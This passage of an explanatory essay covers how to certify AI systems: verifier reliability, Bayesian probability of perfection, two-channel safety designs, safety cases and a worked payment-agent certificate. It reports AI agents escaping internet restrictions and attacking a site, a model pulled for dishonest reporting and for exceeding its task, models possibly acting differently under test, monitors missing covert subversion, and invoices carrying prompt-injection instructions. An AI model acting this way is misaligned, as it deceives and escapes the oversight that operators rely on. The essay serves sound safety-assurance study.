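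Verification tools still sometimes claim to have proved properties that are false. In the 2025 verification competition, one set consisted of 50 problems, each with a counterexample hidden by the designers, so any claimed proof had to be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall that year, claimed to have proved 12 of the 50 false properties, and CORA claimed to have proved 18. The main ranking gave both tools points for these answers.

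On 200 problems using CIFAR-100 photographs, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results contradict each other on at least 19. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Wrong answers on ordinary problems are harder to notice, because usually nobody knows the right answer. If every tool wrongly claims a proof, the organisers have no disagreement to investigate. The best remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Checkable proofs matter more now that AI writes verifiers, since people may not have read the code of a tool like vibecheck closely, and with such a proof they wouldn't need to.

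### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Checkable proofs already exist for conventional programs, and AI has greatly reduced the work of producing them. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. Anthropic did the project with a partner company, Theorem.

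The seL4 team proved that the code does what a full specification of the system requires, while many of the new proofs concern narrower properties. One, for a library used with RISC-V processors, shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that run without crashing but give the wrong result. Still, memory errors are among the main ways attackers break into software, and ruling them out for so many libraries would have been far too expensive until recently.

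A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it matters little that an AI wrote the proofs. The statement being proved needs much more care. A model asked to verify a payment program could produce a flawless proof that the program always returns a number, which would be nearly worthless. People still have to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof, and decide whether it covers what they need.

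Engineers also have to make sure the proof applies to the program that actually runs. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety-critical software, lists several ways this can fail. Engineers may change the design after it has been verified, the compiler may translate the code wrongly, or the processor may not carry out an instruction as the compiler assumes. The chapter recommends a separate rigorous demonstration for each step from the requirements to the machine instructions. At Darlington, engineers compared the code with its specification by hand. If proofs took less work, such checks could become routine for every release.

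Formal verification can prove properties of the ordinary code around a model, such as a program that enforces spending limits. It can also prove that the software running the network multiplies the right matrices and never reads another customer's data from memory. These proofs do not cover the behaviour stored in the model's weights, so fully verified software can still run a dangerous model.

Verifying ordinary software still helps a certifier considerably, because it removes some of the faults that an attacker, or an AI agent trying to escape its restrictions, often depends on.

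### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to extend proof from the surrounding code to what the AI does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with three additional parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

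A huge network might only propose a plan or write a small controller. The verifier could then check that output, so no one would necessarily have to understand or verify the network itself. If the verifier found no proof, the system would fall back on something safer. This would avoid the main obstacle in the competition, which is the size of the network.

The other obstacles remain, and critics have concentrated on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most involve bodies, minds and societies, for which no sufficiently accurate models exist, and that nobody can measure the present state of these systems completely enough to predict them. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection on a much smaller scale.

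The proposal partly anticipates this problem, because a world model can include its own uncertainty by allowing for many possible outcomes. But if a model of traffic allows other drivers to do anything, every journey could end in a crash, so the verifier cannot approve any of them. If it allows only reasonable driving, the guarantee no longer holds when somebody drives unreasonably. The modeller has to choose something in between, and only data about real drivers can justify that choice.

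The idea already works on a small scale where the surroundings obey known equations. One set of problems in the 2025 competition concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The specification limits how far a prediction may violate physical and safety constraints, such as the maximum load on each line. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 properties, found counterexamples to 5 and left 6 undecided. However, the problems' designers note that the variations in demand they allowed do not exactly match physical laws.

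Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme based on similar ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. Of the three parts, the verifier has improved most visibly, through faster tools and AI-written proofs. Nobody has produced a credible world model and specification for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people. AI may well help draft them too, but a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the model. People would still have to compare the model's predictions with what happens to find out whether it is true.

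## Combining tests, inspection and proof into a certification decision

A clean test record supports an upper limit on how often a system fails, while inspection and proof support a belief that it has no faults of a given kind. A certifier usually has both kinds of evidence and must reach one decision. An assessor can combine them in one calculation by stating the belief as a probability of perfection, the probability that the system has no faults of the relevant kind.

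### What a belief in perfection adds to the tests

Suppose an assessor has studied a program and is 90 percent confident that it has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. The program then passes 1,000 random tests. The assessor still has no opinion on how often the program would fail if it did have a fault, and conservative Bayesian inference fills that gap with the least favourable answer. If p is the probability of perfection, n the number of clean tests and q the failure rate of a faulty program, the expected PFD after the tests is

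(1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ · q / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the method uses whichever q makes this largest. A high q is not the worst case, because the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and neither is a very low q, because the fault would hardly matter. Here the worst q is slightly above one in 1,000. A program with that failure rate passes 1,000 tests about 35 percent of the time, so the tests reduce the assessor's doubt from 10 percent to 3.8 percent. Multiplying 3.8 percent by q gives an expected PFD of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 25,000.

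An assessor with only the tests, who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, gets about 10⁻³. The 90 percent belief is therefore worth as much as some 24,000 further clean tests. Weaker beliefs are worth much less:

| Probability of perfection before the tests | Highest expected PFD after 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
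| 50 percent | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90 percent | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99 percent | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even with an expected PFD of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, the assessor can be only 90.9 percent confident that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴. The worst case for this claim is a faulty program that fails just over once in 10,000 demands. Such a program passes 1,000 tests 90 percent of the time, so passing them adds only 0.9 percentage points to the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence. Reusing the worst case from the expected-PFD calculation would give 96 percent, which is too high. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake because an assumption that is cautious for one measure can be optimistic for another.

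The tests add almost nothing to the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence when the claim is that the program will handle its next million demands without a failure.

### Where 90 percent could come from

Bertolino and Strigini would use a developer's record with similar programs to estimate the probability that a new one is free of faults. If 29 similar programs had all proved fault-free, an assessor could claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of such programs are fault-free. But someone would have to use or study each of the 29 long enough to be sure it had no faults, and companies seldom make that many programs that are similar enough.

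Formal proof can also support the belief that a system won't fail, but it doesn't establish it. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) distinguishes correctness from perfection. A correct program meets its written specification, while a perfect one never does anything that people would afterwards recognise as a failure. The flight software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was correct in this sense but not perfect.

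Rushby ranks the ways a proof can mislead. The greatest worry is that engineers have written the wrong formula. Next is a gap in the proof, for instance between the verified design and the code that runs. A faulty proof tool comes last, because Rushby knew of no case in which anyone had used a false result from a major verification system. For a small, carefully verified program, Rushby thinks an assessor could reasonably put the chance of imperfection at around one in 10,000, of which the tool would contribute no more than one in 100,000.

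These figures are one expert's judgement. To support a figure of one in 10,000 from a track record alone, an assessor would need about 30,000 similar verified programs with no faults. The figure for the tool does not apply to verifiers for neural networks, which still sometimes report proofs of false properties.

Even a 90 percent probability of perfection is very hard to defend for a large language model. A model that samples its replies usually gives every possible next word some probability, so every harmful text has some chance of appearing. Unless the settings cut off unlikely words, the model's probability of perfection is zero, and an assessor can claim at most that failures are extremely rare. The record of similar systems doesn't support a higher figure either, since all five models that Angell and colleagues tested sometimes gave harmful replies.

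Developers do not claim to know their models well enough for such a belief. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on limited tests and observations. It also reports that, surprisingly, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate for real use.

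### The method applied to self-driving cars

A self-driving car cannot be perfect, if only because a tyre can burst on a motorway. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with an engineering goal. In their example, the goal is for the car to be a hundred times less deadly than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets it. They also assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Under these assumptions, the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million.

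A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5 percent chance over the longer distance RAND calculated. The shorter test only has to reduce the assessor's doubt from 10 percent to 5 percent, so most of the final confidence comes from whatever justified the initial 90 percent confidence.

By the same formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas without a prior belief the requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million. The worst case after a death is a prior under which a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal. For a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises the requirement to 3.88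 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts with equal weight on every rate.

That worst case is far-fetched, and a little more knowledge makes it much less severe. If the assessor could justify a belief that no car does better than one death in 10¹¹ miles, the 1.6 billion miles would fall to about 710 million. But the result is still sensitive to a single event, so the definition of failure is very important. An assessor of Waymo's cars would have to decide in advance whether a fatal crash caused by another driver counts as a failure.

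Under this method, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates lower than that.

Zhao and colleagues expect the 90 percent to come from separate safety subsystems with simple jobs, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, rather than from the neural networks that drive the car. Engineers can build these subsystems without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods.

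### A complex channel beside a simple one

The Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is a much simpler hardwired system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out what an assessor can claim for a pair like this.

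Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. On a dangerous demand, the system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that never happens. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is therefore no more than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and does not vary from one demand to the next, so a failure of A on a particular demand makes it no more likely. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

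PFD ≤ (failure probability of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

Suppose random testing supports a failure rate of 10⁻³ for A, and analysis supports a 10⁻³ chance that B is imperfect. The whole system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then at most 10⁻⁶. Testing the whole system to that level would take three million tests without a failure, while testing A to 10⁻³ takes only 3,000.

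An assessor could not simply multiply the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of two channels that have only test results behind them. Suppose both channels always fail on one particularly difficult demand in 1,000 and never fail on any other. Each has a PFD of 10⁻³, and so does the pair. In general, the joint failure probability is the product of the two PFDs plus the covariance of the channels' failure rates across demands, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, judge that working out this dependence is about as hard as assessing the whole system from scratch. Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately written programs do not fail independently, although using several still improved reliability considerably on average.

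The 10⁻⁶ failure rate is also an average over two very different possibilities. It implies one expected failure over a million dangerous demands. But there is a 99.9 percent probability that B is perfect, in which case there are no failures. Otherwise B has a fault, and in the worst case there are about 1,000 failures. If a company installs the same B in every product, either all of them have the fault or none do.

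Burns and Littlewood extend the result to systems that run continuously, replacing A's probability of failure on demand (PFD) with an hourly failure rate. In their design, engineers estimate A's timing from measurements. B runs only the essential code, and engineers calculate the longest time it could take. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and B has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the system misses at most one deadline per million hours on average.

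Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Assuming perfection simplifies the mathematics but is not essential. If the simple channel's only fault makes it fail on at most one demand in 10 million, that fault can add no more than 10⁻⁷ to the system's PFD.

### What both channels can get wrong

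The multiplication fails if one mistake can defeat both channels. They may rely on the same broken sensor, or their designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a third number, C, the probability of a common cause that makes both fail. The bound becomes

PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × (failure probability of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical systems, uses that value in the example. The bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and common causes account for nine-tenths of it. Making A ten times more reliable would lower the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible where the channels share almost nothing, but they suggest 10⁻⁵ because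 C also has to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B.

The result therefore holds only under these conditions:

- The system has a safe state, and B can bring it there without A's help.
- B can recognise every situation in which A is failing dangerously.
- B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, and its requirements are right.
- The channels share as little as possible, and C covers what they do share.
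- The tests of A follow the operational profile, and the oracle is sound.

Some AI systems fail the first condition. Stopping is usually safe for a reactor, but Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut and blocked the streets. A monitor that stops a car too readily can also cause rear-end crashes. Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary interventions as a separate kind of failure, with its own limit, because a second channel that can act alone makes these interventions more common.

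The second condition rules out most uses of a chatbot. A small program can check whether a payment exceeds $1,000, but not whether a paragraph of medical advice will hurt the reader. A search for forbidden words could miss harmful advice that contains none of them and reject good advice that contains several.

If B can recognise only a share d of A's dangerous failures, the bound (leaving out common causes) becomes

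PFD ≤ (failure probability of A) × [(1 − d) + d × (probability that B is imperfect)].

With both probabilities at 10⁻³ and a d of 90 percent, the PFD is at most about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than if B recognised every failure. If B recognised only one failure in five, like the commercial judge in *Catching One in Five*, the PFD would be 8 × 10⁻⁴, hardly better than A alone. Proving B's code correct would barely improve either figure, because the failures that B cannot recognise account for nearly all of the total.

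A company could use a second language model as the filter, which would recognise many more harmful replies. But that model would also be a complex channel, and test results would be the only evidence of its reliability. The assessor would have to measure how often both models fail on the same reply instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

Changing the task so that a simple program can recognise the danger sometimes works better. A pharmacy's chatbot might choose from 200 answers that a pharmacist has approved, while a small program blocks any other text. An inspector could verify that program completely. The chatbot could no longer invent a dose, but it could still choose the wrong answer for a patient, so the assessor would have to measure how often that happens.

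### Safety cases

An assessor needs to set out all these claims and show how they depend on one another. Engineers do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts from a claim about the whole system, such as a limit on the rate of some accident. Engineers then divide this claim into smaller ones about parts of the system or particular hazards, until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

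If the conclusion depends on every smaller claim, the doubts about those claims can add up. Ten claims with 2 percent doubt each leave up to 20 percent doubt about the conclusion. Removing all doubt about nine of them would still leave 2 percent. An assessor should therefore spend the most effort on the weakest necessary claim, even when another is easier to strengthen.

Claims can also depend on one another in ways that a list conceals. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models work secretly against their developers:

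1. Training did not reward such subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim matters most to the argument, because seeing no subversion in tests or in use is much weaker evidence if monitors would have missed it. If an assessor thought that monitors would detect only 20 percent of attempts, five attempts would have a 33 percent chance of all going unnoticed.

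### Current practice in aviation and at OpenAI

Aviation already uses the two-channel idea for conventional software. Rushby describes 1996 guidelines that allow a function needing Level A, the strictest assurance level, to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. Rushby and Littlewood's result gives that practice a mathematical basis. The same design would also be an obvious way to bring a neural network into an aircraft, provided the monitor can recognise the network's dangerous outputs.

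Regulators have been cautious about relying on the network itself. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them and excludes those that keep learning in service. EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning documented control over the data, training and testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. Neither document was a binding standard. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

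Approving only fixed models makes sense statistically, because test results apply only to the version tested. Documented control over training is weaker evidence, much like DO-178C's objectives for conventional software.

OpenAI began to introduce safety cases in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and tests of alignment. They also call for written dissent before a training run and approval by senior leaders.

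OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, when the model has wider access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Several layers of protection are meant to limit the harm if one fails.

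Of these layers, isolation is the most like a simple verified channel. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and inspectors can look for routes to the internet without understanding the model. In September, an agent found a gap in the company's earlier internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of the new system, which is a good way to find gaps but cannot show that there are none. Monitoring is more like a second complex channel, because it works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. An assessor therefore cannot multiply the layers' failure rates without evidence about how often they fail together.

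Mowshowitz thinks, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that even the full September guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but would be far better than existing practice. Mowshowitz would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give assessors more data, because attempts are more common than successful breaches.

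In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month. A good record for one version was evidently weak evidence about the next, although OpenAI's tests did catch the difference.

### A certificate for a payment agent

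Suppose a company wants to certify the AI agent that pays its suppliers, together with the small program that limits it to $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day without a person's approval. The company receives 20 invoices each working day, or 5,000 a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It asks for a one-year certificate for one version of the agent, with two claims:

1. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than one ordinary invoice in 1,000 leads to a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong supplier.
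2. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the agent will not pay out more than $5,000 on any day of the year without approval, whatever the invoices contain.

The company can afford the limit in the first claim, which allows about five wrong payments a year, each of no more than $1,000 unless a person approves it. The second claim also has to cover attacks by criminals, since anybody can send an invoice with hidden instructions to the agent.

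**Ordinary invoices.** The assessor has the agent process the 10,000 invoices from the past two years in a copy of the payment system. The oracle is unusually good because auditors have confirmed the right amount and supplier for each invoice, and a short program can check the agent's payments against them. The agent makes three wrong payments, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.078 percent on its error rate. A kind of invoice that never appeared in those two years could make up 0.02 percent of future invoices, and the assessor assumes the agent would get all of these wrong. The total is 0.098 percent, just inside the limit of 0.1 percent.

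For the daily limit, the assessor assumes that the agent, which is the complex channel, fails with probability 1, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The limit then holds only if the simple program is correct and cannot be bypassed. An inspector compares the program with its three-row table, and a proof checker confirms that the running total can never exceed $5,000 without an approval.

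The inspector also lists every account the agent can use, and finds that one of them has a password for the company's bank. The agent could use it to pay suppliers directly, without going through the limiting program. The assessor refuses the certificate, although the agent never used the password in any test and the proof is sound.

The company removes the password and gives the limiting program the only account that can send money. After a second inspection, the assessor puts the chance of a fault in the program at 0.2 percent and the chance of a way round it at 0.5 percent. The total of 0.7 percent is below the 1 percent that the second claim allows. Both numbers are judgements, and supporting the 0.2 percent with a track record would take about 1,500 similar programs without a fault. The assessor therefore states both numbers in the certificate, with the reasons, so that another assessor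 can dispute them. An assessor who put the chance of a way round the program at 1 percent would have to refuse the certificate.

Neither claim rules out a criminal stealing $5,000 every working day, which would come to $1.25 million over a year. As a condition of certification, the assessor requires a person to check all payments against orders once a week, which would limit the loss to about $25,000 before somebody noticed.

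With that condition, the assessor grants the certificate. These findings would have led to a refusal:

| Finding | Why the assessor would refuse |
|---|---|
| A fourth wrong payment in the tests | The bound on ordinary invoices rises to 0.11 percent |
| The developer had used the same invoices to adjust the agent | The results no longer predict how it handles new ones |
| The agent behaves differently when it recognises a copy of the payment system | The measured failure rate may not apply in real use |
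| The agent can edit the limiting program or approve its own payments | The proof no longer limits what the agent can spend |

The certificate lapses if the company changes the model, its instructions or the agent's permissions. It also lapses if the invoices change substantially, for example because the company starts buying abroad.

Suppose the company then asks the assessor to extend the second claim to the agent's emails to suppliers, so that it covers any promise to spend more than $5,000. The limiting program can't recognise a promise in free text. The assessor could test a sample of emails and certify a failure rate for ordinary correspondence, but would have to refuse to certify that the claim holds whatever a supplier writes. The company could keep that claim by having a person approve every email before the agent sends it, or by stating in its contracts that only a signed order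 commits it to pay.
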